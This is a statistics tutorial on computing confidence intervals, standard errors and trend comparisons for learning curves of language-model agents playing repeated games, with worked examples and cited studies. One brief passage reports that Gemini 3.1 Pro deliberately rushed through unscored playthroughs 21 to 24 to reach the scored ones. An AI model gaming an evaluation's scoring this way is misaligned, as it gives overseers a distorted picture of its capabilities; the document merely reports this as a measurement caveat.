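# Confidence Intervals and Trend Slopes for Learning Curves from a Few Noisy Games

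## What a learning curve from repeated games shows, and where its noise comes from

A learning curve is a plot of performance against experience. Researchers draw learning curves for rats in mazes and for reinforcement-learning programs, which learn from rewards. In 2025 and 2026 they also became common for language-model agents, programs in which a large language model reads the state of a game and chooses the next move. The agent plays one game repeatedly and keeps some record of what happened. Researchers plot its score against the game number and look for a rise.

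A learning curve from repeated games is meant to show whether an agent plays better after experience than before, which is different from whether it plays well. Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, separate the skill a player shows within a single game, by reasoning from the rules and searching through moves, from what the player learns over many games. Players with the same average score can differ widely in how much they improve. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Learn2Play Bench*, gave the model Kimi K3 several kinds of memory and had it play twenty unfamiliar text games. Two of the memories led to the same average score, 48.0 on a normalised scale, but scores rose by 16.9 points between the early and late games with one and by 1.8 with the other.

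The research organisation Epoch AI says in *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) that a system that could learn unfamiliar tasks on the job would be much more capable than current ones. It would also be harder to check for dangerous capabilities before release, since it could acquire them afterwards. In that report, the score curves over thirty playthroughs of the board game Earthborne Rangers looked flat. By October, Epoch AI's page for the same test, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, showed that in one setting Claude Opus 5.5 reached five more objectives (out of 21) with ten playthroughs than with two. So some agents improve with practice and some do not, but it is hard to tell which when single scores vary so much.

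### The experiment and the plot

A game is one complete play from start to final score. A run is one sequence of games by an agent that starts with no experience. The agent reads the instructions, plays the first game to the end and receives a score. Then the game resets, and the agent keeps only what the experimenters allow, such as the full transcript of its moves, a list of lessons it wrote for itself or a folder of notes. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, usually don't change, so the first game can affect the second only through this record. *AstronautBench* (2026) uses the video game Outer Wilds because the game already works this way. Its world resets every 22 minutes, and only the player's knowledge carries over.

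After the last game the experimenters wipe the record and start a new run from nothing. Separate runs share no experience, and that makes the run the unit of repetition. (The vocabulary in the papers varies. A game may be an "episode" or a "playthrough", a run may be a "trial", and some authors write "run" for a single game.)

In a variant of the design, the experimenters periodically save the agent's memory and test each saved state, called a checkpoint, on a separate set of games. *S3Gym* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which the agent first explores under lenient settings and then takes its stored experience into stricter, unseen games.

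Either way, the scores form a grid. In the plain design, the grid has one row per run and one column per game, and the researchers average each column. Five runs of ten games give fifty scores and ten averages. The learning curve plots those ten averages in game order.

A finished plot shows the column averages as points, a 95 percent confidence interval around each point, and a fitted straight line whose slope is the change in score per game. The intervals appear as vertical bars or as a shaded band along the whole curve. They are calculated with a method whose intervals contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated experiments. The true value is the average over infinitely many runs by the same agent, which nobody can observe.

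The average curve may resemble none of the runs behind it. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that the mean can look smooth while every individual agent behaves erratically. Suppose each of five runs jumps from 20 to 80 points in a single step, but each at a different game. The average then rises in five steps of 12 points, which looks like gradual improvement even though no run improved gradually.

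The horizontal axis counts games, and games differ in length. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, one agent spends 9,999 steps exploring in its first game, while another finds the goal in 100 steps. By the second game, the first agent seems to have learned much faster, though it has had about a hundred times as much practice.

A low score doesn't always mean a lack of skill either. Epoch AI told its agents that only the final playthroughs would count. In the thirty-playthrough setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as quickly as it could to reach the scored ones, so a dip at that point in the curve doesn't reflect what the agent had learned.

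### Where the spread comes from

Suppose two runs of the same agent score 72 and 31 in their sixth games. Several things could have caused the difference.

One source of noise is luck inside the game. *AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck, chooses a route and fights monsters. Chance decides which cards come up and in what order, which rewards the game offers and how the map branches, so an agent can't win again just by repeating the moves of a winning game.

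Scores still vary without this kind of luck. The games of Li and colleagues are deterministic, so the same moves always lead to the same result, and in half of them the agent faces the same situation every time. In one of these, a game about discovering reaction recipes called PrimordialSoup, OpenAI's coding agent Codex improved by 16.8 points on average over three runs, with a standard deviation between runs of 33.3. All of that spread came from the agent, since the game involves no chance.

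Part of the noise comes from the way language models produce text. The model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely token and so behave identically every time. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested this in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, using 500 programming tasks and ten repetitions for each of their agents. The share of tasks solved still varied between repetitions at temperature 0, because rounding and the batching of requests on the servers disturb the calculation. The attempts usually diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the small differences then grew into different strategies. A game of several hundred moves leaves at least as much room for this divergence as a coding task does.

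The starting position and the opponent also affect the score. Experimenters often change the position from game to game to see whether the agent has learned a rule or only memorised a route, but an easy position can then look like progress. In a game about assigning hotel guests to rooms, one agent scored 100, revised its plan and scored 115. The guest list had changed in between, so Li and colleagues take the revised plan as evidence of learning, but not the 15-point gain. *MEMO*, a paper on improving language models that play games, reports that when several models play each other, small deviations compound from turn to turn and the other players' reactions amplify them. The wording of the prompt also shifts the results.

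Starting positions affect the curve very differently depending on whether the runs share them. If each run gets its own deal of the cards, good and bad deals tend to cancel in the average. But if every run gets the same easy deal in game seven, all the scores rise together, and the curve has a bump that no number of extra runs with that deal will remove. The interval around that point won't reveal the problem either, because it is calculated from differences between runs, and a shared deal raises them all. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly distinguishes, for question-and-answer tests, noise from the model's sampling from noise due to the choice of questions. Answering a fixed set of questions repeatedly does not reveal the second kind.

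Last, runs differ in what the agent learned. Patterson and colleagues compare the variation among learning programs to nature and nurture, because programs may start with different random weights and then have different experiences. Language-model agents normally start from the same weights, so only nurture is left, but its effect can be large. In one run of the game GemForge, the agent tried a single fusion, jade with opal, and got slag. By the fifth game its prompt forbade all fusions at that level and the next, including ones it had never tried, and its score had been stuck at 83 for three games. Unlike bad luck with the cards, which affects only one game, a wrong lesson stays in the notes and can lower the score in every later game of the run.

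When the sources of noise are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up. If the deal alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 16 points and the model's sampling alone would give 12, the total is √(16² + 12²) = 20 points, not 28. Removing all the sampling noise would still leave a standard deviation of 16 points.

### Standard deviation and standard error

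The per-game standard deviation is the typical distance of a single game's score from the average score at that point in the sequence. For example, if scores run from 0 to 100 and are roughly bell-shaped, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, about two games in three end between 30 and 70. The standard deviation depends on the agent and the game, so more runs improve the estimate of it but do not make it smaller.

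The standard error is the typical distance of an estimate from its true value, and it does shrink. Take the mean of five runs at one point of the curve. The variance of a single score is 20² = 400. The sum of five independent scores has a variance of 5 × 400 = 2,000. Dividing the sum by 5 to get the mean divides the variance by 25, which leaves 80, and the square root of 80 is 8.9. In general

standard error of the mean = per-game standard deviation / √(number of runs),

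which here is 20/√5 = 8.9 points. Three runs give 11.5 and ten give 6.3. Halving the figure for five runs takes twenty.

The number under the root is the number of runs, because each point of the curve averages one game from each run. If the games were independent, the average of all fifty would have a standard error of only 20/√50 = 2.8 points, but that average measures how well the agent plays overall. Measuring improvement requires comparing early games with late ones, and there are only five scores at each point.

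The rule can also be used in reverse, to estimate how much noise a large average hides. In the coding experiments of Bjarnason and colleagues, the share of solved tasks had a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points between repetitions. Each share is an average over 500 tasks, so a single attempt, scored 0 for failure and 100 for success, has a standard deviation of about 1.5 × √500, or 34 points. The invented 20 points are not an extreme assumption by comparison.

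Plots and tables often show one of these quantities where readers expect the other. For Claude Opus 5 in one set-up, Li and colleagues report an average improvement of 21.3 ± 3.1 points and state that 3.1 is the standard deviation between runs. The standard error of their three-run average is 3.1/√3 = 1.8. Neither number is the half-width of a 95 percent confidence interval, which is larger than the standard error, and much larger with so few runs.

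### Why there are so few runs

The obvious remedy is more runs, and researchers know it. What stops them is time and money.

Cheng and colleagues' agent takes a median of about 80 minutes to play a game of Slay the Spire 2. Runs can be played in parallel on different machines, but the games within a run must be played in order because each one uses the memory from the one before, so a run of ten games takes over thirteen hours. For the main comparison, the team froze the agent's memory and played ten games per condition. The agent won three of ten games without stored experience and six of ten with a library of strategic advice. The team calls even this doubling directional rather than statistically decisive.

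In the experiments of Li and colleagues, the cost per game ranged from less than one cent for a small model to about $3 for Claude Opus 5 with the transcripts of its earlier games in every prompt. Fifty games at the higher price cost about $150, which is affordable. But the team compared 31 agent configurations on twenty games, and three runs of each configuration on each game already came to 1,860 runs.

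Epoch AI began with one to three runs per model, raised that to at least ten in July 2026, and cut it to five for its larger experiments in September so that it could run more kinds of experiment. It also dropped its 18-playthrough runs, which were expensive and showed little that the ten-playthrough runs did not.

Typical designs in 2026 use either three runs of five or ten games, or one run with ten games at each checkpoint. Li and colleagues chose the three-run design, as did Cheng (2026) in *PlayCraft*.

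### An invented experiment

Nobody knows the true learning curve in a real experiment, so consider an invented one. An agent plays five runs of ten games each, with scores from 0 to 100. Every score is an independent draw with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, so each of the ten points on the plot has a standard error of 8.9. The agent learns nothing, so its true learning curve is a horizontal line at 50.

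## Computing the interval at each point from a handful of runs

The standard error of 8.9 points assumes a per-game standard deviation of exactly 20, which is known only because the example is invented. Real experimenters must estimate the standard deviation from the five scores at each point. This estimate can be far off, and the most common formula for a 95 percent interval does not account for that error.

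### One point, worked through

Suppose the tenth games of the five invented runs end with scores of 35, 60, 88, 52 and 75. The calculation has five steps:

1. Mean: the scores add up to 310, and 310/5 = 62.
2. Sample standard deviation: the scores differ from 62 by −27, −2, 26, −10 and 13, and the squares of these differences add up to 1,678. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives 419.5, and the square root is 20.5.
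3. Standard error: 20.5/√5 = 9.2.
4. Critical value: a table of the t distribution gives 2.78 for 95 percent confidence and 4 degrees of freedom (the number of runs minus one).
5. Interval: 2.78 standard errors are about 25 points, so the interval runs from 37 to 87.

In general

95 percent t interval = mean ± t × sample standard deviation / √(number of runs).

Step 2 divides by 4 instead of 5 because the mean of five scores lies in the middle of those scores, so they are closer to it than to the true mean. Here the true mean is 50, and the squared distances from 50 add up to 2,398. Dividing by 4 corrects for this on average. By default, NumPy's standard deviation function divides by the full number of scores, which with three runs gives a result 18 percent too small.

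The number under the root is the number of runs, even when each run supplies many scores. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (Krishnamachari, 2026) describes the common mistake of simulating a network once, recording a million packet delays and using a million as the sample size. The resulting interval is far too narrow because all the delays come from the same simulation and share its random variation. The remedy is to reduce each run to one number first. If five runs each play ten test games at a checkpoint, the experimenters average the ten games within each run and compute the interval from the five averages. With a single run, an interval from ten test games describes only performance with that run's notes, and another run might have produced quite different notes.

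### Why the multiplier is not 1.96

Many papers multiply the standard error by 1.96 however few runs they have. That number comes from the normal distribution, where 95 percent of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. In the worked example, it would give an interval from 44 to 80, 36 points wide instead of 51.

That would be correct if 9.2 were the true standard error. But five scores from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 have a sample standard deviation below 10 in 9 percent of cases and above 30 in 6 percent. When it is below 10, the bar is less than half as long as it should be and often misses the true mean. Bars that are too long in other experiments don't make up for these misses, because lengthening an interval that already contains the true mean doesn't reduce the number of misses.

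William Gosset, who published under the name Student, worked out the correction in 1908. His t multipliers are larger than 1.96 by just enough to restore 95% coverage. For normally distributed scores, the coverage is exact at any sample size, as *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes.

| Runs | t multiplier | Real coverage of "95 percent" bars made with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | 81% |
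| 5 | 2.78 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 92% |

With three runs, then, nearly one bar in five misses the true mean, and not one in twenty.

Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation*, used 1.96 with ten runs of a program that learns to steer tiny medical robots. Correct bars would be 15 percent longer, which is a minor fault. As a check on two of its results, the team recomputed the bars in two ways: with the same formula from only five runs, and from all ten runs with the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the observed runs. The results agreed closely. But both alternatives also tend to give bars that are too short when runs are few, so their agreement could not have exposed the problem. (The bootstrap has advantages for skewed scores, but Krishnamachari prefers the t interval below about eight runs, and *Performance uncertainty in medical image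 analysis* (2026) found that it covered the mean better than three bootstrap methods in samples of ten.)

Coverage can also fall short for reasons other than the multiplier. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) simulated model comparisons with noise from both the runs and the test images. When most of the noise came from differences between runs, nominal 95 percent intervals covered the truth 83.5 percent of the time with two runs and 94 to 95 percent with five to eight. When the runs' scores were more strongly correlated, coverage was 72.5 percent with two runs and about 90 percent with five.

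Intervals are least reliable when the repetitions are not independent. In five-fold cross-validation, researchers split a dataset into five parts and test on each part a model trained on the other four, so the five training sets largely overlap. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found that "95 percent" intervals made from five such results with 1.96 covered the truth only 55 percent of the time. With five independent, normally distributed results, they would have covered it 88 percent of the time, so using 1.96 with so few results explains only a small part of the shortfall. The paper estimates that the intervals are too narrow by a factor of about 1.7, and replacing 1.96 with 2.78, the t value for five results, would widen them by a factor of only 1.4. Runs of a game-playing agent are also not independent if notes from one run leak into the next, and using the t value does not correct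 the interval for that.

Patterson and colleagues point out that a t interval is valid even with two runs, though the multiplier is then 12.7. But two or even five scores are too few to show whether the distribution is roughly normal, as the interval requires. They conclude that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims, and that even thirty can be too few when the distribution is heavily skewed. Krishnamachari suggests ten as a practical minimum and calls thirty comfortable. By either standard, most learning curves of language-model agents rest on too few runs, and a correctly computed interval at least makes this visible.

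### What the interval covers

The interval from 37 to 87 estimates the agent's true average score in the tenth game. About one in twenty intervals computed this way doesn't contain the true average, and experimenters can't tell from their own data whether theirs does. In the invented experiment the true average is 50, so this interval contains it.

The confidence interval estimates the mean tenth score, not the score in any single run. Two of the five scores used to compute it, 35 and 88, lie outside it. A range with a 95 percent chance of containing the tenth score of a sixth run would need a half-width of 2.78 × 20.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or 62 points. That range runs from 0 to 124, which covers the entire scoring scale of 0 to 100.

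If a five-run experiment is repeated in full, the new average lands inside the original 95 percent confidence interval in about 88 percent of cases. The rate is below 95 percent because the new average has an error of its own.

Sometimes the spread between runs is what matters, for instance when an agent must work reliably every time. Patterson and colleagues recommend tolerance intervals for this, which are ranges that contain a chosen share of all possible runs, say 90 percent, with a chosen confidence, say 95 percent. The calculation takes percentiles of the observed scores and widens the range between them to allow for the small sample. With more runs, a tolerance interval settles at the true spread instead of shrinking towards zero width as a confidence interval does.

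Patterson and colleagues demonstrate the tolerance interval on 50 runs, and it needs about that many. Without assuming a distribution shape, the range from the lowest to the highest of five scores has only an 8 percent chance of containing 90 percent of all possible results. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes 46 runs. Assuming a normal distribution helps little, because the interval for the worked example is then about 62 ± 88. With three to ten runs, plotting each run as a thin line or a row of dots behind the average is more useful, and it also lets readers check the calculation.

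### Standard deviation, standard error or confidence interval

A plot could show the five scores in the worked example with an error bar of ±20.5 (the standard deviation), ±9.2 (the standard error) or ±25 (the 95 percent t interval), and readers couldn't tell which it was from the bar alone.

With few runs, a standard deviation bar can be shorter than the confidence interval, as it is here, so it is not a conservative choice even though it doesn't shrink as runs are added. A standard error bar is in effect a confidence interval with a low confidence level, covering the true mean 63 percent of the time with five runs and 58 percent with three. Patterson and colleagues advise against plotting standard errors, since authors might as well choose a confidence level and plot the corresponding interval.

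*Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reproduces the checklist that authors complete for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Authors should make clear whether an error bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. They may use bars of one standard error if they say so. The checklist's recommendation is to describe a bar of two standard errors as such, rather than as a 96 percent confidence interval, unless the authors have checked that the errors are normally distributed. This is sound advice for small samples even when the errors are normal, because with five runs an interval of two standard errors either side of the mean contains the true mean only 88 percent of the time.

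The label should also specify what varies. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports standard deviations in its tables and 95 percent confidence bands in its main figures, and explains that the standard deviations describe differences between 20 test tasks, not between training runs. Without that note, a reader might think they measure how repeatable the training is.

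If the label and the number of runs are known, converting a bar is simple. The half-width of the 95 percent t interval is the length of the bar, measured from the mean to one end, times the factor in this table:

| Bar on the plot | 3 runs | 5 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample standard deviation | 2.48 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| One standard error | 4.30 | 2.78 | 2.26 |
| 1.96 standard errors | 2.20 | 1.42 | 1.15 |

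The two results of Li and colleagues quoted earlier each come from three runs. For Claude Opus 5, an average improvement of 21.3 points with a standard deviation of 3.1 gives an interval from about 14 to 29, well above zero. For Codex in PrimordialSoup, an average improvement of 16.8 points with a standard deviation of 33.3 gives an interval from −66 to 100. The averages are similar, but the Codex result is compatible with a large decline as well as a large improvement.

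### Comparing two points

Checking whether two points' bars overlap is a common but improper test of whether the points differ, because the errors of two independent averages partly cancel. The standard error of their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, which is less than the sum of the two standard errors.

Suppose five runs with memory and five separate runs without it each have a standard error of 9 points at game ten. The difference between the two means then has a standard error of √(9² + 9²) = 12.7 points. The two groups together supply 8 degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier is 2.31, so the 95 percent interval for the difference excludes zero once the gap is just over 29 points. Each group's own 95 percent interval extends 25 points either way, so the two overlap until the gap reaches 50 points, and a reader who waits for them to separate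 will dismiss many real differences. Standard error bars separate at a gap of only 18 points, so a reader who relies on them may accept a difference when the 95 percent interval for it still includes zero.

A correct test can still give a false alarm. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) compared two reinforcement-learning programs on a simulated running task, with five runs each. The 95 percent bars hardly overlapped. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave a p-value of 0.031, meaning that if the programs were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur about 3 percent of the time. The difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, but the programs actually performed the same. At that threshold, one in twenty comparisons between equally good programs gives a false alarm, and you can't tell from the data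 which ones are false.

The first and last points of a learning curve need a different calculation, because they come from the same runs. If the two scores in a run tend to be high or low together, the formula for independent groups gives the wrong standard error. The solution is to subtract within each run and treat the differences as the data. Here are the tenth games from the worked example beside the first games of the same runs:

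| Run | Game 1 | Game 10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 35 | −7 |
| 2 | 72 | 60 | −12 |
| 3 | 57 | 88 | 31 |
| 4 | 35 | 52 | 17 |
| 5 | 19 | 75 | 56 |
| Mean | 45 | 62 | 17 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 28.0 and a standard error of 12.5. The multiplier is again 2.78, and the interval is 17 ± 35, or −18 to 52. So an agent that learns nothing has gained 17 points from first game to last, and the interval correctly leaves room for no gain at all. (This holds for a pair of games chosen in advance. Ten points make 45 pairs, and the pair with the largest gap will often look significant by chance.)

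Paired differences are valid whether or not the two scores in a run are related. When they are unrelated, as in the invented experiment, pairing loses a little precision, because five differences give 4 degrees of freedom where two separate groups would give 8. When the scores share a source of noise, subtraction removes it, which can make the estimate much more precise.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026) compares two versions of a language-model agent using paired runs. Groups of sixteen agents searched a map for high payoffs over fifteen rounds. In the default version, almost every agent began at the centre of the map. The other version added one sentence telling agents to choose their first location at random. Both versions played the same 480 combinations of map and communication network, so subtracting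 one version's payoff from the other's on each combination removed the effect of map difficulty. The added sentence raised the average payoff by 9.4 points, and the reported t statistic of 15.8 implies a 95 percent interval of roughly 8.3 to 10.6. This interval treats the 480 differences as independent, though they come from only 60 maps. Counting each map only once would widen it to at most about 6 to 13.

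### Intervals for the whole curve

All the intervals so far are pointwise, meaning that each has a 95 percent chance of covering the true value at its own point. A reader judging the whole curve relies on all of them at once. If ten intervals are independent, the chance that all ten cover their true values is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. So in about four out of ten repetitions of the invented experiment, at least one interval would miss the true learning curve, which is a horizontal line at 50.

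The lengths of the bars also depend partly on chance. With five runs per point, there is a 61 percent chance that at least one of the ten sample standard deviations is below half its true value. An unusually short bar in the middle of a curve therefore doesn't show that the agent became more consistent there.

The simplest way to cover the whole curve is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the points. For ten points, each interval may miss 0.5 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. The chance that at least one misses is then at most ten times 0.5 percent, or 5 percent, whether or not the points are independent. With five runs, the multiplier rises from 2.78 to 5.6, and the interval in the worked example becomes 62 ± 51, or 11 to 113. The corrected multiplier is 14.1 for three runs and 3.7 for ten.

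Much of this extra width comes from estimating the spread separately at every point. If the per-game standard deviation is the same along the whole curve and the games are independent, experimenters can average the ten sample variances and take the square root. This pooled estimate has 40 degrees of freedom instead of 4, which lowers the multiplier to 2.02 for a single point and 2.97 for all ten together. In the invented experiment, the bars would be about ±18 pointwise and ±27 for the whole curve. The standard deviation may not be constant for real agents, because scores close to the maximum, for example, have little room to vary.

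Longer curves make the problem worse. Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, plotted curves with 501 checkpoints, each the average of 50 runs with a 95 percent interval. If each interval does have 95 percent coverage, then on average about 25 of the 501 will miss the true value. The misses tend to come in stretches, because neighbouring points come from the same runs and the authors smoothed the curves. A stretch where two bands separate is therefore weaker evidence of a difference than it looks.

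To compare learning speeds, the paper uses each run's average score over the first 100,000 steps instead of relying on the bands. It matches the runs of two programs by random seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and takes the 50 differences. In a traffic-control task, the paper's program scored 1.7 points higher (interval 1.5 to 2.0) than a program that had the task's hidden rule from the start. Because this comparison uses a single interval, it needs no correction for the number of points on the curve.

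## Scores that are skewed, bounded or dominated by one game

The t interval has exactly 95 percent coverage only when the scores are normally distributed, and in many games they are far from normal. If an agent can only win or lose, there are just two possible scores. A game may have a floor at zero, which the agent scores whenever it dies early, or a ceiling that a good agent keeps reaching. In open-ended games, a single lucky game can score more points than the next ten combined.

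A floor or ceiling does little harm to the confidence interval when most scores aren't near it. The interval may extend past the possible scores, for instance from 60 to 110 on a scale that ends at 100. Experimenters can cut it off at 100 without losing any coverage, because the true mean can't be higher.

Skew is more serious. As *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* explains, the t interval can work for scores that aren't normal, but only if the sample standard deviation varies independently of the sample mean. When large scores are rare, a sample without any has both a low mean and a small standard deviation, so the interval is shortest when it is centered too low.

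Suppose the agent in the invented experiment still learns nothing and averages 50 points, but each game now has a 90 percent chance of ending with 20 points and a 10 percent chance of ending with 320. At any point on the curve, there is a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) that none of the five runs gets the large score. All five scores are then 20, the standard deviation is zero, and the interval shrinks to the single value 20, which is 30 below the true mean. If one run gets the large score, the mean is 80 and the interval runs from −87 to 247. Overall, the interval contains the true mean in only 41 percent of experiments.

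### Win rates

Suppose four of five runs win their tenth game. The textbook interval for a win rate p from n games, also called the Wald interval, is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

which here is 80 ± 35, or 45 to 115 percent. The t interval, with wins scored as 100 and losses as 0, is even wider, from 24 to 136. If all five runs win, p(1 − p) is zero and both intervals shrink to a single point at 100 percent, as if five wins proved that the agent never loses.

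The error in the textbook formula is that it calculates the standard error from the observed win rate. Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It contains every true win rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from that true rate. Take a true win rate of 40 percent. Five games then have a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/5), or 22 points, and the observed 80 percent is 1.8 standard errors away, so 40 percent belongs in the interval. For a true rate of 30 percent the distance is 2.4 standard errors, so 30 percent doesn't. Solving for the two boundaries gives

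centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

with z = 1.96. For four wins in five, the centre is 67 percent and the half-width 29, so the interval runs from 38 to 96 percent. The centre is closer to 50 percent than the observed rate, which keeps the interval between 0 and 100 and prevents it from collapsing.

A simple Bayesian calculation gives nearly the same answer. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the win rate before any games, which here treats every win rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. After w wins and l losses, the win rate has a beta distribution with parameters w + 1 and l + 1. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, which statistical software can compute in one line. Unlike a confidence interval, this "credible interval" has a 95 percent probability of containing the true win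 rate, given the prior.

| Wins in 5 games | Textbook interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 to 103% | 23 to 88% | 22 to 88% |
| 4 | 45 to 115% | 38 to 96% | 36 to 96% |
| 5 | 100 to 100% | 57 to 100% | 54 to 100% |

If the true win rate is 80 percent, the textbook interval from five games contains it 67 percent of the time and the Wilson interval 94 percent. With three games, the textbook interval's coverage can't exceed 75 percent at any win rate, because three wins or three losses produce an interval of zero width, and at least a quarter of experiments end that way. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends the Wilson interval for agents that operate phone apps because its coverage stays close to 95 percent even with three attempts. Its coverage can still fall short at extreme win rates.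 If the true rate is 97 percent, the Wilson interval from five games contains it only 86 percent of the time, because a single loss lowers the upper end to 96 percent.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova tested these methods by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100 percent and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100. Textbook and bootstrap intervals were too narrow, and even with 100 results, the textbook interval's coverage was only 92.5 percent. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every size. The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95 percent coverage but is usually wider than necessary. For five wins in five games, it runs from 48 to 100 percent.

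The main simulation favoured the Bayesian interval because the true success rates came from the same uniform distribution that its prior assumes. When the true rates were mostly high or mostly low, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as good as the textbook interval's, a weaker result than in the main simulation. The Wilson interval needs no prior and is the simpler choice for a single win rate.

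*GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used Wilson intervals for nine language models playing six arcade-style games. Each model played five levels of each game five times. None of the models won any of its 25 attempts at Boulderdash, and the Wilson interval for zero wins in 25 is 0 to 13 percent. A model with a true win rate of 10 percent would lose all 25 about 7 percent of the time, so the result doesn't prove that any of the models can't win.

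Comparing two win rates takes even more games. Cheng and colleagues recorded three wins in ten games of Slay the Spire 2 without stored experience and six in ten with it. The Wilson intervals for these win rates are 11 to 60 percent and 31 to 83 percent. Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison for small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37, which supports the team's caution. With five games per condition, even five wins against none gives a p-value of 0.008, which may not remain significant after correction for many comparisons. The GVGAI-LLM team ran 697 such tests comparing pairs of models on individual levels and found no significant difference after correction.

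The Wilson and Bayesian formulas require independent games, so when each run plays ten test games at a checkpoint, the right choice is still a t interval computed from one win rate per run. A win rate over ten games is also closer to normally distributed than a single win or loss, because it can take eleven values instead of two.

### The bootstrap

For scores that aren't just wins and losses, many researchers use the bootstrap, which doesn't assume the distribution has a particular shape. The five tenth-game scores from the previous section, 35, 60, 88, 52 and 75, can serve as an example.

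1. Draw five scores at random from these five, putting each one back before the next draw. One such resample is 60, 60, 88, 35 and 75.
2. Calculate its mean, 63.6.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Sort the 10,000 means and discard the lowest and highest 2.5 percent. The remaining range is the 95 percent interval.

The bootstrap interval is about 46 to 78, or 32 points wide, while the t interval for the same scores is 51 points wide. The bootstrap interval is narrower because it treats the five observed scores as the whole population, which amounts to dividing by 5 instead of 4 when estimating the spread, and because it has no counterpart to the larger t multiplier. For normally distributed scores, its actual coverage with five runs is about 85 percent, lower than the 88 percent from using 1.96 in place of the t multiplier.

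With three runs, the percentile bootstrap hardly works at all. On average, 1 in 27 resamples, or 3.7 percent, consists of the lowest score three times. Since that is more than 2.5 percent, the lower end of the 95 percent interval is always the lowest score, and by the same argument the upper end is always the highest. The interval is therefore just the range of the three scores. For any symmetric distribution, all three scores lie on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval covers the mean only 75 percent of the time.

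The bootstrap does worse when large scores are rare, because no resample can contain a score that didn't occur. In the example with scores of 20 and 320, it also returns a single point at 20 whenever the five runs miss the large score, and five wins in five games likewise produce a single point. A simple repair for win rates is to add one invented success and one invented failure before resampling. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this raised coverage to 95 percent or more for all the rates and sample sizes it tested. But the Wilson interval needs no resampling, and in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* it had better coverage than three unmodified bootstrap methods, though the advantage was small with about 50 or more results.

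In *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) tested how many runs the bootstrap needs. They ran eight learning programs on fourteen simple tasks, about 334,000 times per combination, to learn the true averages almost exactly. They then drew 1,000 small datasets of each size from these results and checked how often bootstrap intervals failed. The intervals became reliable at 10, 50 or 100 runs per program and task, depending on how the team weighted the tasks in the overall score. The weighting that needed only 10 runs was reliable because its intervals were so wide that they could hardly separate one program from another. The team advises against relying on the bootstrap for general benchmarks with fewer than 100 runs. Their test was stricter than a learning curve requires, since the intervals for all eight programs had to be correct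 at once.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports more optimistic results for the bootstrap. The analysis combines scores from 26 Atari games, resampling the runs separately within each game. The intervals had good coverage from about ten runs per game but were too narrow with three. However, ten runs on each of 26 games supply 260 scores, while a point on a learning curve from five runs has only five. Agarwal and colleagues consider the bootstrap less useful for a single task with few runs.

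Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated AI evaluations with fewer than 100 results and also warns against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software reports no statistics below 15 results, which would rule out nearly every point on the learning curves discussed here. This cutoff is stricter than necessary for roughly normal scores, where the t interval remains valid, but it is reasonable for heavily skewed scores because no formula can account for large scores missing from the sample.

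### Medians, trimmed means and logarithms

Another approach is to replace the mean with an average that a few extreme scores can't dominate. One option is the median, which is the middle score. Another is the interquartile mean, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarter of the scores and averages the rest. Agarwal and colleagues recommend it for combining results from many games. For the five scores above, the mean is 62, the median is 60, and the interquartile mean is 62.3, the average of the middle three scores. With three scores, a quarter is less than one score, so software that rounds down leaves nothing out and returns the ordinary mean.

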